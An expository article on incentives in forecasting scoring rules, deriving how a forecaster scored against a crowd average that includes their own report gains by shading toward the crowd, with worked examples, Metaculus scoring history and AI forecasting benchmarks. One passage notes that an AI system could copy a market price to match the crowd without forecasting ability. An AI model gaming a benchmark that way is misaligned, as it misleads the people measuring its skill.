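# Incentives when a forecaster is scored against a crowd average that includes their own forecast

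## Proper scores and scores relative to a crowd

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists developed the first ones to check weather forecasts. Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms now use them to rank people and award prizes. Organisers often prefer to report how much better or worse a forecaster did than the crowd. The crowd's forecast is some average of everyone's forecasts on the same question. In many cases that average includes the forecaster's own forecast, so forecasters help set the standard they are measured against.

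In the smallest possible crowd, two people, Ada and Ben, forecast whether a bill will become law this year. Ada has seen Ben's report of 40% and, after taking it into account, still believes the probability is 80%. The organiser averages the two reports and scores each person by how far they beat the average. Should Ada report 80%?

Under squared error, Ada does best by reporting about 67% instead of her true belief. Standard scoring rules usually make honesty the best policy, but that guarantee depends on a condition that doesn't hold here.

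### Squared error and the logarithmic score

A forecaster reports a probability r for an event whose outcome y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The squared error is (r − y)², and lower is better. A report of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. For a yes/no event, this is also called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who introduced it in 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

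The logarithmic score, which they credit to a 1952 paper by Good, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Higher is better this time, and the best possible score is 0. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome no chance scores minus infinity.

A score is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a large forecasting platform, gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster put on the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six would score 0.72 on average by reporting 17%, but 0.80 by reporting 5%.

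Squared error passes. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects an error of (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p. Multiplying out and regrouping gives

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not involve r, so the forecaster cannot change it. The term (r − p)² is never negative and is zero only at r = p, so squared error is strictly proper. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) lists the same two terms, with p(1 − p) as the "entropy" of the Brier score, the error that remains even for an honest forecaster, and (p − r)² as its "divergence", the error added by misreporting.

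For the logarithmic score the expected value is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope with respect to r is

p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r) / (r(1 − r)),

which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it. The expected score therefore climbs until r = p and falls afterwards, and the logarithmic score is strictly proper too.

For Ada, with her belief of 80%, the two scores look like this when nobody else's forecast enters into it:

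| Ada's report | Expected squared error (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | −0.592 |
| 70% | 0.17 | −0.526 |
| 80% | 0.16 | −0.500 |
| 90% | 0.17 | −0.545 |

Both columns are best at 80%, but a small departure from it worsens either score very little. MacKay (2025) explains why in *Who has the best probabilities?* The expected score is flat at the true belief, so the expected loss from a small misreport grows with the square of its size. For squared error the loss is exactly that square, so a misreport of ten points loses 0.01 and a misreport of two points loses 0.0004. For the logarithmic score it is roughly the square divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true belief, so the same misreport loses much more when p is close to 0 or 1. Because the expected score is so flat near the true belief, even a small incentive from another source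 can move the best report away from it.

### Why organisers subtract a crowd's score

Raw scores depend heavily on which questions a forecaster answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who always reports the correct base rate b has an expected squared error of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. The paper imagines a set of fifty questions of each kind. One forecaster predicts the rare-event questions perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses, and averages about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but cuts the error on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster looks clearly better, even though the first predicted half of the questions perfectly.

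The problem gets worse when forecasters answer different questions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that comparisons across different sets of situations confound a forecaster's skill with the predictability of what is being forecast. Their example is the weather in different places and seasons.

In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) gave seven AI language models the same forty yes/no questions from the prediction market Manifold. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in squared error, and differences between models for 0.5%. On two other sets of forty questions, under a slightly different procedure, the questions' share was 77% and 61%, and the models' share was 3.2% and 7.5%. Jenkins and Cardei note that seven models are too few to estimate the models' share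 precisely, and people might differ more from one another than these models did. Still, if forecasters answered different questions, ranking them by raw error would mostly reflect which questions they answered.

Forecasters can also lower their average squared error by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that a forecaster with this goal who currently averages 0.16 should skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even when they know that probability exactly.

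Subtracting a crowd's score corrects for much of this, because a hard question is hard for the crowd too. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used this method on 55,463 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They subtracted the forecaster's squared error from that of the local crowd, defined as the median of the preceding eleven forecasts on the question. They wanted a running measure of the question's difficulty, not the most accurate crowd forecast they could build.

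Organisers of AI benchmarks do something similar. ForecastBench, a public leaderboard for AI forecasters, adjusts scores on questions taken from prediction markets using the market's squared error, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the adjusted score as the forecaster's error minus an estimate of the question's difficulty, plus the mean difficulty, which puts the result back on a familiar scale. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes a variant that subtracts the average error of all the AI systems on each question, to correct for which questions each system answered.

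A second reason to subtract the crowd's score is that a forecaster can copy the crowd. An AI system that can look up the market price can match the crowd without any forecasting ability of its own. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose that ambitious benchmarks measure a system's edge over the human crowd, which is zero for a forecaster who copies the crowd exactly.

Relative scores do not remove every incentive to pick questions. Sempere and Lawsen note that a forecaster who wants a high average relative score should still skip questions on which they expect to beat the crowd by less than usual. This problem goes away if the organiser adds up the scores instead of averaging them. It concerns which questions to answer, which is a separate matter from what to report on them.

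### Subtracting something the forecaster cannot affect

Call the crowd forecast that serves as the standard the benchmark, c. The relative score is the forecaster's score minus the benchmark's, with signs arranged so that higher is better. For squared error that means the benchmark's error minus the forecaster's:

relative score = (c − y)² − (r − y)².

(Sempere and Lawsen subtract the other way round, so that lower is better. Nothing hangs on this.) Taking expectations and using the identity above,

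expected relative score = expected error of the benchmark − (r − p)² − p(1 − p).

Suppose that the forecaster's report has no influence on c. Then the first and third terms don't depend on r, so the forecaster does best by making (r − p)² zero, which means reporting honestly. The same argument applies to the logarithmic score and to any other proper score. More generally, Gneiting and Raftery observe that a proper score remains proper when any function of the outcome is added to it, and Waghmare and Ziegel call such an addition "inconsequential".

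This works even if the benchmark is not fixed in advance, is unknown to the forecaster, or is based on much better information than the forecaster has, as long as the report does not move it. If the organiser scored Ada against Ben's 40% alone, she would expect the benchmark's error to be 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. An honest report would then give her an expected relative score of 0.16, and a report of either 70% or 90% would give her 0.15. Ben's forecast, which she considers poor, raises her expected score but does not change which report maximises it.

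Unlike subtracting a reference forecast's score, dividing by it can distort incentives even when the forecaster has no influence on the reference forecast. Meteorologists often use skill scores, which do both, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the reference forecast is 10%, the forecaster believes 20%, and the skill score is 1 − (r − y)²/(0.1 − y)². The organiser divides the forecaster's squared error by 0.81 if the event happens and by 0.01 if it does not. Errors in the second case therefore count 81 times as heavily, and the forecaster does best by reporting about 0.3%. The benefit of such hedging fades when the organiser averages over many independent forecasts before dividing, a result Gneiting and Raftery attribute to Allan Murphy.

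### The premise that the benchmark stays put

So the guarantee for relative scores depends on the report not moving the benchmark, which is easy to overlook. Sempere and Lawsen examined the rule on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, two platforms that averaged squared error over the life of a question and could score it relative to the aggregate forecast. They wrote the relative score as an integral over time of the forecaster's squared error minus the aggregate's, and split the integral in two. They said the aggregate's part is "outside the forecaster's control" and replaced it with a constant, C.

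Sempere and Lawsen were concerned with a different flaw. The platforms multiplied a forecaster's score by the fraction of time the question was open that the forecaster had an active forecast, and the two wanted to prove that this weighting is improper. In their example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% does best by reporting 74%. A slight movement in the aggregate hardly matters compared with a distortion that large, and treating the aggregate as constant is a fair simplification when the crowd is large.

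For relative scores in general, however, the step is exactly right only when the aggregate leaves out the forecaster's own report, making it a leave-one-out benchmark. It is approximately right when the aggregate includes the report but barely responds to it. In a simple average of n forecasts, raising one report by ten points raises the average by one point if n is 10 and by a hundredth of a point if n is 1,000. With two forecasters, the average moves by five points, which is too much to treat it as constant. If Ada drops from 80% to 70%, her own expected error rises by only 0.01, while the benchmark falls from 60% to 55%, further from what she believes.

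Crowd predictions differ in whether they include the forecaster's own report. The local crowd in Karvetski and colleagues almost never did (an earlier forecast by the same person was included 35 times out of 55,463). In the *Predict Scoring FAQ* from Cleaning the Glass, a basketball statistics site, the crowd prediction is the median of every user's latest forecast.

### Notation and ways of combining forecasts

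Working out what happens when the benchmark does respond takes a few symbols.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In Ada's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Belief | The probability the forecaster actually holds, after using everything they know, including any crowd forecast they can see | 80% |
| r | Report | The probability the forecaster submits | Her choice |
| m | Others' aggregate | The crowd forecast without this forecaster's report | 40% |
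| c | Benchmark | The crowd forecast that serves as the standard, including the report unless the text says otherwise | 60% if she reports 80% |
| w | Own weight | The report's share of the benchmark, 1/n in an equally weighted mean of n forecasts | 1/2 |

The gap is m − p, everyone else's view minus the forecaster's belief. Ada's gap is −40 percentage points. Shading means reporting a value between p and m, as Ada would if she reported 67%.

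How c depends on r is a matter of how the organiser combines the forecasts, and three methods cover most cases. The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

c = wr + (1 − w)m.

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities of yes and no sum to one. For a yes/no event this amounts to averaging log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability x are ln(x/(1 − x)):

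ln(c/(1 − c)) = w ln(r/(1 − r)) + (1 − w) ln(m/(1 − m)).

With reports of 80% and 40% at equal weight it gives 62%, against 60% for the linear pool.

The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two when there is an even number of them. A forecaster's own report has no fixed weight in the median. If three people report 30%, 40% and 80%, the median is 40%, and it stays there as long as the third person reports anything above 40%. If they report between 30% and 40%, their report is the median, and any change they make within that range moves the benchmark by the same amount.

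## Averaging scores compared with scoring an average

With the linear pool, the logarithmic pool or the median, the organiser combines the forecasts and then scores the result. The organiser can instead score each forecast and then average the scores. People might call either result "the crowd's score", but the numbers differ. If Ada reports 80%, Ben reports 40% and the bill becomes law, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. Their average forecast is 60%, which has a squared error of 0.16.

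The order of scoring and averaging also matters for incentives. Including Ada's own report in the average forecast changes what she should report, while including her own score in the average score does not.

### An average of scores that includes one's own

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the scores of n forecasters, with higher values better (for squared error, put a minus sign in front). The organiser gives forecaster i the difference between their score and everyone's average:

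Sᵢ − (S₁ + … + Sₙ)/n.

Forecaster i's own score appears twice here, once in full and once inside the average with a weight of 1/n. Collecting the two gives

(1 − 1/n) Sᵢ − (1/n) × (sum of the others' scores).

The forecaster's report doesn't affect the others' scores, so only the first term matters in choosing what to report. That term is a proper score multiplied by a positive constant, so honest reporting still maximizes its expected value for any n above 1.

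The whole expression also equals (1 − 1/n) times the difference between the forecaster's score and the average of the others' scores. Including the forecaster's own score in the average therefore only scales down the relative score. Metaculus gives an example with three forecasters whose log scores are −1, 1 and 2. (Log scores can be positive on questions about continuous quantities.) Their scores relative to the average of the other two are −2.5, 0.5 and 2. Relative to the average of all three, they would be two thirds as large, at −1.67, 0.33 and 1.33.

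The scaling factor can still matter when an organiser adds up scores from different questions. It is 0.5 for a question with two forecasters and 0.99 for one with a hundred, so questions with few forecasters count for less. That might affect which questions people put effort into, but not what they should report.

The proof works only if the forecaster's own score has a fixed weight in the average, which it would not have in a median of scores. The proof also applies to group baselines in reinforcement learning, where the average reward of several attempts at a task is subtracted from the reward of each.

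### Competitive scoring rules and wagering mechanisms

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. These payments add up to zero, so forecasters can bet among themselves without a sponsor. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that the rule keeps forecasters honest because a forecaster's report can't affect the amount subtracted from their own score.

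Kilgour and Gerchak's rule requires everyone to stake the same amount. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008) allowed different stakes in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*. In their mechanism, a player's profit is their wager multiplied by the difference between their score and the wager-weighted average of all players' scores, including their own. The factor from the previous derivation appears in their proof of truthfulness as 1 minus the player's share of all the money wagered, which equals 1 − 1/n when wagers are equal.

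Suppose Ada stakes $30 and Ben $10, and the organiser scores each forecast as 1 minus its squared error. If the bill becomes law, Ada scores 0.96 and Ben 0.64. Ada's factor is 1 − 30/40 = 1/4, so she wins 30 × 1/4 × 0.32 = $2.40. Ben's factor is 3/4, so he loses 10 × 3/4 × 0.32 = $2.40.

Including one's own score only changes the scale, but Lambert and colleagues include it because it stops people from gaining by splitting or merging accounts. Suppose that Ada and Ben each stake $10 and the organiser compares every account's score with the wager-weighted average score of the other accounts, without the extra factor. If Ada splits her money between two accounts with the same forecast, each account is compared partly with the other, and her total gain or loss falls by a third. Conversely, two people who agree and expect to win could increase their winnings by pooling their money in one account.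 Under the mechanism of Lambert and colleagues, neither splitting nor pooling changes the total gain or loss.

Both of these proofs treat other people's reports as fixed, but those reports may carry information about the outcome. For example, Ada might think that Ben is more likely to report a high number if the bill is going to pass. Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty is still optimal in this case when there is a single prize and a forecaster's chance of winning it depends on the difference between their score and the others' average score. Honest reporting maximises that chance because Ada can't change Ben's expected score through her own report, even if she doesn't know what it is.

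### Why an average forecast behaves differently

Now suppose that the organiser scores the average forecast. In a linear pool, the benchmark's distance from the outcome is a weighted average of two distances:

c − y = w(r − y) + (1 − w)(m − y).

Squaring it gives

(c − y)² = w²(r − y)² + (1 − w)²(m − y)² + 2w(1 − w)(r − y)(m − y).

The first term on the right is a fraction of the forecaster's own squared error, and they can't control the second, so including oneself would again be harmless with only these two terms. The harm comes from the last term, which multiplies the forecaster's distance from the outcome by everyone else's. Its expected value contains (r − p)(m − p), which changes with the report whenever the forecaster disagrees with the others.

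At the honest report, r = p, the terms in (r − p)² have zero slope, and the expected relative score has a slope of 2w(1 − w)(m − p). If the relative score were a positive multiple of a smooth proper score plus something the forecaster couldn't affect, this slope would be zero for every value of m. It is zero only when m = p, w = 0 or w = 1, so the relative score can't be written in that form. Ada's slope is 2 × ½ × ½ × (−0.4) = −0.2, so lowering her report from 80% to 79% raises her expected relative score by almost 0.002.

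A standard identity shows where the incentive comes from. The average of several squared errors equals the squared error of the average forecast plus the variance of the forecasts, V, which is their mean squared distance from their own average. With equal weights, therefore,

score against the average forecast = score against the average error − V.

The score against the average error is the harmless one. V is a penalty for disagreement within the crowd, and forecasters can reduce it by moving their own report towards everyone else's. For Ada, the expected values are:

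| Ada's report | Score against the average error | Variance of the two forecasts | Score against the average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0750 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 |
| 80% | 0.0800 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 70% | 0.0750 | 0.0225 | 0.0525 |
| 66.7% | 0.0711 | 0.0178 | 0.0533 |
| 60% | 0.0600 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |

V is the same for everyone who answers the question, so when Ada shades her report, the change in V raises Ben's score by as much as her own. The difference between their scores doesn't depend on the benchmark. If Ada only wanted to increase her expected lead over Ben on questions they both answer, she would still do best by reporting 80%. The distortion arises when she cares about the size of her relative score, for example because the organiser pays her in proportion to it or compares her with people who answered other questions.

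### The geometric mean before and after rescaling

With the logarithmic score, averaging several forecasters' scores gives the same result as scoring the geometric mean of their probabilities. Metaculus uses this fact to rewrite its Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of the others. This equals 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the forecaster's probability to the geometric mean of the others' probabilities, using the probabilities they gave to the outcome that occurred.

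This is still an average of scores, even though it looks like a comparison with a crowd forecast. Including the forecaster's own forecast in the geometric mean would not change the incentive.

The geometric means add up to one only if everyone agrees, and otherwise they have to be rescaled to make a forecast. For Ada and Ben they are √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.566 for yes and √(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.346 for no, a total of 0.912. Dividing both by 0.912 gives the logarithmic pool, 62% for yes and 38% for no.

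Write G for the geometric mean on the actual outcome, including the forecaster's own probability q for that outcome, and Z for the total of the geometric means over both outcomes. The pool gives the actual outcome a probability of G/Z, so the relative score is

ln q − ln(G/Z) = (ln q − ln G) + ln Z.

The bracket is the harmless comparison with an average of scores. The extra term, ln Z, is zero when everyone agrees and negative otherwise, so it has the same role as −V for squared error. If Ada reports 80%, she expects to gain 0.167 from the bracket and lose 0.092 to the extra term, for a total of 0.075. If she reports 70%, she expects to gain 0.155 and lose 0.048, for a total of 0.107. She therefore does better by reporting 70% than 80%, although 80% would be her best report without the rescaling.

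### Metaculus' change of score

Metaculus has used both kinds of benchmark. Its older Relative score compared a forecaster's log score with that of a median forecast. In November 2023, Metaculus switched to Peer scores, along with Baseline scores, which compare forecasters with chance. It introduced a method based on Peer scores for tournaments in March 2024.

In an essay on the trade-offs, Metaculus gave two main reasons for replacing the Relative score. First, most forecasters had negative Relative scores because the Community Prediction, the site's aggregate forecast, is very hard to beat. Many found this demoralising, and it discouraged them from entering tournaments. Peer scores, by contrast, always average zero on every question. Second, Metaculus had considered improving its method of combining forecasts, but a better Community Prediction would have lowered everyone's Relative score.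 Neither reason concerns forecasters moving their own benchmark. The essay credits the idea behind Peer scores to Nuño Sempere, who wrote the study of forecasting platforms with Lawsen.

Whether forecasters could move the median depends on whose forecasts it included, and Metaculus' documents conflict on this. The trade-offs essay describes the Relative score as a comparison with the Community Prediction, which is a median of all forecasters. The Metaculus FAQ defines it as a comparison with the median of all *other* predictions, which would be a leave-one-out benchmark, but the FAQ's explanation of the old tournament rules also refers to the Community Prediction.

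The tournament version of the Relative score in 2022 most likely included the forecaster's own report in the median, judging by a worked example that Metaculus (2022) published to explain tournament scoring. On the first day, forecaster A reports 10% and forecaster C reports 20%. Metaculus scores both against a median of 15%, giving −0.41 and 0.29 after the event happens. If each person's own forecast had been left out, A's benchmark would have been 20% and C's 10%, and the scores would have been −0.69 and 0.69. On the second day the forecasts are 10%, 25% and 90%, and C gets zero because C's own 25% is the median. Metaculus says that real tournaments used the same aggregation as this simplified example.

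Peer scores remove this problem on each question, but prizes can create other distortions. Metaculus now divides tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score and pays nothing for a negative total. It calls this method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, which is a weaker guarantee than the Peer score has on its own.

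### Copying the crowd, and the leave-one-out benchmark

Comparing a forecaster's score with the average score rewards copying. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues, 2014) shows that a player in the mechanism of Lambert and colleagues can make a guaranteed profit whenever the other players disagree. Suppose that two players report 10% and 70%, and a third reports their average, 40%. If the event happens, the third player's squared error is 0.36, while the others' average is 0.45. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.16 and 0.25. The third player's error is 0.09 lower in both cases, or 0.06 lower than the average of all three. A player with a different belief still has a higher expected score from reporting it honestly, but someone who knows nothing about the question can earn a positive score by averaging the others' reports.

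Metaculus points out that the Community Prediction also has a positive Peer score on average, because "the score of the mean is not the mean of the scores". Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who knows nothing about a question should submit the community average rather than skip the question. In the proof, they define the relative score using the average of other people's scores. Elsewhere in the paper, they define it using the aggregate's score, so someone who copies the aggregate gets exactly zero.

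A leave-one-out benchmark, for which c = m, keeps forecasters honest and gives copiers nothing. For squared error the expected relative score reduces to

(m − p)² − (r − p)²,

which is highest at r = p, and a forecaster who copies m gets zero whatever the outcome. This is the undistorted case with which to compare a benchmark that includes the report.

Chen and colleagues consider bets whose payoffs vary smoothly with the forecasts. They prove that if players are to report honestly, expect no loss from taking part, and have no way to guarantee a profit, each player's payoff must be a positive multiple of their own score minus the score of some forecast built only from other people's reports and the wagers.

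The scores, however, no longer add up to zero. With reports of 10%, 40% and 70%, each measured against the average of the other two, the three relative scores add up to −0.135 whether or not the event happens. Someone running a betting scheme can keep the difference as profit, as Chen and colleagues intended. On a public leaderboard, the average forecaster has a negative score, which Metaculus' users had found demoralising.

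## Squared error against a mean that includes the report

A leave-one-out benchmark keeps forecasters honest because their reports can't move it. Suppose instead that the organiser averages everyone's forecasts, including the forecaster's own, and pays the forecaster in proportion to how far they beat that average under squared error. The benchmark is then c = wr + (1 − w)m, and the best report is

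r* = (p + wm)/(1 + w).

The best report is a weighted average of the forecaster's belief and the others' aggregate. When the crowd average weights n forecasts equally, the belief gets n times the weight of the others' aggregate. Ada's best report is (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4)/1.5, or about 67%.

### Deriving the best report

Any forecast x has an expected squared error of (x − p)² + p(1 − p) in the eyes of someone who believes p. This applies to the benchmark as well as to the report. Subtracting one from the other removes p(1 − p) and leaves

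expected relative score = (c − p)² − (r − p)².

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) uses the same cancellation to compare two contestants who answer the same questions. The expected difference between their scores depends only on how far each contestant's forecasts are from the true probabilities. Neither contestant can change the other's error, whereas here the report r affects both terms because c includes r.

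The rest is algebra, and it is simpler in terms of distances from the belief. Let d = r − p be the misreport and g = m − p the gap. The benchmark's distance from the belief is then c − p = wd + (1 − w)g, so

expected relative score = (wd + (1 − w)g)² − d².

The slope of this expression with respect to d is

2w(wd + (1 − w)g) − 2d.

Setting the slope to zero and collecting the terms in d gives (1 − w²)d = w(1 − w)g. Since 1 − w² = (1 − w)(1 + w), dividing both sides by it gives

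d = wg/(1 + w), or in the original symbols r* − p = w(m − p)/(1 + w).

With equal weights, w = 1/n and the shift is (m − p)/(n + 1).

The second derivative of the expected score is 2w² − 2, which is negative for any w below 1, so the point of zero slope, r*, is the only maximum. It lies between p and m, so it is always a valid probability. If w = 1, the report is the whole benchmark, so the relative score is always zero and all reports do equally well.

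The result is easy to check on Ada's two possible outcomes:

| Ada's report | Benchmark | Relative score if the bill passes | Relative score if it fails | Expected relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.120 | −0.280 | 0.040 |
| 66.7% | 53.3% | 0.107 | −0.160 | 0.053 |

Ada thinks the bill has an 80% chance of passing. Shading worsens her score by about 0.013 if the bill passes and improves it by 0.12 if the bill fails, so on average she gains about 0.013.

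The formula also works for forecasts of a quantity, such as next month's inflation rate. Here p is the forecaster's mean estimate, and the variance of the outcome replaces p(1 − p) and cancels in the same way. Both derivations assume that the forecaster knows m and that m doesn't change in response to the report.

### Why the best report moves towards the crowd

If Ada believes the probability is 80% but reports 79%, her expected squared error rises by only 0.01² = 0.0001, because expected squared error has zero slope at her true belief.

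Her change also moves the benchmark from 60% to 59.5%. The benchmark was already 20 points from her belief, and squared error grows faster at that distance. Its expected squared error therefore rises by 0.205² − 0.2² = 0.0020, about twenty times as much as her own.

An honest report brings the benchmark closer to what the forecaster believes, which makes the benchmark harder to beat. Shading the report keeps some of the forecaster's information out of the benchmark, but past a certain point, further shading adds more to the forecaster's own expected error than to the benchmark's. That point is where r − p = w(c − p), so the report is w times as far from the belief as the benchmark is. Ada's best report is 13.3 points from her belief, which leaves the benchmark 26.7 points from it.

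Ada still believes the probability is 80% when she reports 67%, so she hasn't learned from the crowd. Her report would mislead anyone who takes it as her opinion, and anyone who relies on the average, which falls from 60% to 53.3%.

When payment is proportional to the relative score, a forecaster gains nothing extra by standing out from the crowd. If Ada moved from 80% to 81%, she would make her own forecast worse and the benchmark better. Exaggerating disagreement with the crowd can help when only the winner gets a prize. *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022) cites earlier work showing that experts in such contests have an incentive to move towards their private information to set themselves apart.

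### What goes wrong if the average is treated as a constant

If the forecaster or the organiser treats c as a constant, they get a slope of −2d for the expected relative score, and honesty looks optimal. This omits the term 2w(c − p), which is the effect of the report on the benchmark's error. Sempere and Lawsen's simplification omits the same term because it replaces the aggregate's score with a constant.

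The same omission has occurred in machine learning. Negative correlation learning trains several neural networks whose outputs will be averaged, adding a penalty to each network's error to push its output away from the average. The original derivation treated the average as constant when one network's output changes. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, call this "clearly an incorrect assumption" and redo the calculation without it. For M networks, they find that the penalty's contribution to the slope needs an extra factor of 2(1 − 1/M).

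The mistake did little harm there, because the researcher chooses the strength of the penalty and can adjust it to account for a constant factor. The inventors of the method told Brown and colleagues that they had made the assumption partly for this reason. A relative score has no such setting, so leaving out the term hides a distortion that still affects the forecaster's incentives.

### How far the report moves

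The shift is w/(1 + w) of the gap. This fraction increases with w but stays below one half, so the best report is always closer to the forecaster's belief than to the others' aggregate. With equal weights and at least two people, the fraction is at most one third, the value in Ada's case. It can be larger only if the forecaster has more than half the weight, for example because the organiser gives more weight to people with good track records.

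If the forecaster agrees with the others, the gap and the shift are both zero. The expected relative score is then −(1 − w²)d², so any misreport lowers it.

How much a forecaster should shade depends on the size of the gap between the two beliefs, not on where it lies on the probability scale. Two equally weighted forecasters who are 30 points apart should each shade by 10 points if the other reports honestly, whether their beliefs are 35% and 65% or 1% and 31%. This holds for squared error with a linear pool, but not for logarithmic scores.

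### What the forecaster gains by shading

An honest forecaster has an expected relative score of (1 − w)²(m − p)². At the best report, the benchmark's distance from the belief is g/(1 + w) and the report's distance is wg/(1 + w), so the expected relative score is

(1 − w²)g²/(1 + w)² = (1 − w)(m − p)²/(1 + w).

Subtracting the honest score from this gives

gain over honesty = w²(1 − w)(m − p)²/(1 + w).

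This gain equals 1 − w² times the square of the shift. In a large crowd, 1 − w² is close to 1, so the gain is almost exactly the shift squared. The shift falls roughly like 1/n, so the gain falls roughly like 1/n². A larger crowd reduces both the benefit of each point of shading and the number of points worth shading.

The gain also equals the increase in the benchmark's expected error minus the increase in the forecaster's own. Shading increases the benchmark's expected error by w²(2 − w²)g²/(1 + w)² and the forecaster's by w²g²/(1 + w)². The first increase is 2 − w² times the second, so in a large crowd shading raises the benchmark's expected error by about twice as much as the forecaster's.

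The following table gives the results for a forecaster who believes 80% when the others average 40%. All forecasts have equal weight.

| Crowd size n | Best report | Shift (points) | Benchmark's added error | Forecaster's added error | Gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | −13.3 | 0.0311 | 0.0178 | 0.0133 |
| 10 | 76.4% | −3.6 | 0.00263 | 0.00132 | 0.00131 |
| 100 | 79.6% | −0.4 | 0.0000314 | 0.0000157 | 0.0000157 |

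Going from ten people to a hundred divides the shift by about 9 and the gain by about 83.

The gain is w²/(1 − w²) times the honest forecaster's expected score, or 1/(n² − 1) times with equal weights. This fraction is one third for two people, about 1% for ten and about 0.01% for a hundred. It does not depend on the size of the disagreement, because the gain and the honest score are both proportional to the square of that size.

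A forecaster can benefit without knowing the formula. The expected score is a parabola, so any shift in the right direction that is less than twice the best one gives a better expected score than an honest report. For Ada, that means any report between 53.3% and 80%. In a crowd of a hundred, the range is only 0.8 points wide, so on a platform that accepts only whole percentages, a forecaster with these numbers does best by reporting 80%.

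*Scoring Probability Forecasts by a User's Bets Against a Market Consensus* uses a different kind of score: the profit someone would make by betting on a forecaster's probabilities against a market price, which is a consensus of the competing forecasts. The paper proves that a similar incentive under this score, each trader's incentive to "hedge or fudge", disappears when the market contains enough forecasts.

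### Rewarding the crowd's accuracy instead of penalising it

If shading comes from a reward for making the benchmark worse, then a reward for making it better should push reports in the opposite direction. A proposal by Sempere and Lawsen provides a way to check this. They were concerned that competition discourages forecasters from sharing information, and they suggested a "collaborative" scoring rule:

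S = α × (forecaster's squared error) + β × (aggregate's squared error) − γ × (prior's squared error).

The prior is a forecast the organiser produces, and its error doesn't depend on anyone's report. The paper calls S the reward, but S adds up errors, so the name makes sense only if the organiser pays more for a lower S. With α and β positive, a forecaster then benefits when the aggregate becomes more accurate.

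Suppose that the aggregate is a linear pool that includes the forecaster's report. The part of the expected cost that depends on the report is

αd² + β(wd + (1 − w)g)².

The same steps as before give the best misreport:

d = −βw(1 − w)g/(α + βw²).

The minus sign means that the report moves away from the others' aggregate. The second derivative, 2α + 2βw², is positive, so this report minimizes the cost. Setting α = 1 and β = −1 turns the collaborative rule back into the relative score, and the formula again gives wg/(1 + w). The sign of β therefore determines the direction of the distortion, because it determines whether the forecaster wants the aggregate to be accurate or inaccurate.

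If a forecaster in a crowd of ten believes 80% and the other nine average 40%, their best report depends on how the score treats the average's squared error. When that error is added to their own with equal weight, they should report about 83.6%. When it counts four times as much as their own, they should report about 93.8%. In both cases they give up some expected accuracy to move the average towards their belief. Under the relative score, which subtracts the average's error from their own, they should report about 76.4%, giving up some accuracy to move the average away from their belief.

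The shift is much larger when α is zero and only the aggregate's accuracy matters. The forecaster then tries to make the average equal their belief, which requires a misreport of −(1 − w)g/w. Peker studied this case with people predicting how many heads would come up in 100 flips of a biased coin. In one example, if a participant's best estimate is 65 and the other four members of the crowd predict 60, the participant should report 85, because (85 + 4 × 60)/5 = 65. With a relative score and the same estimates, the best report would be about 64.2.

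Peker wanted this exaggeration. When several experts have seen some of the same evidence, each includes it in their forecast, so a simple average gives it too much weight. Experts can correct the average by exaggerating their private information.

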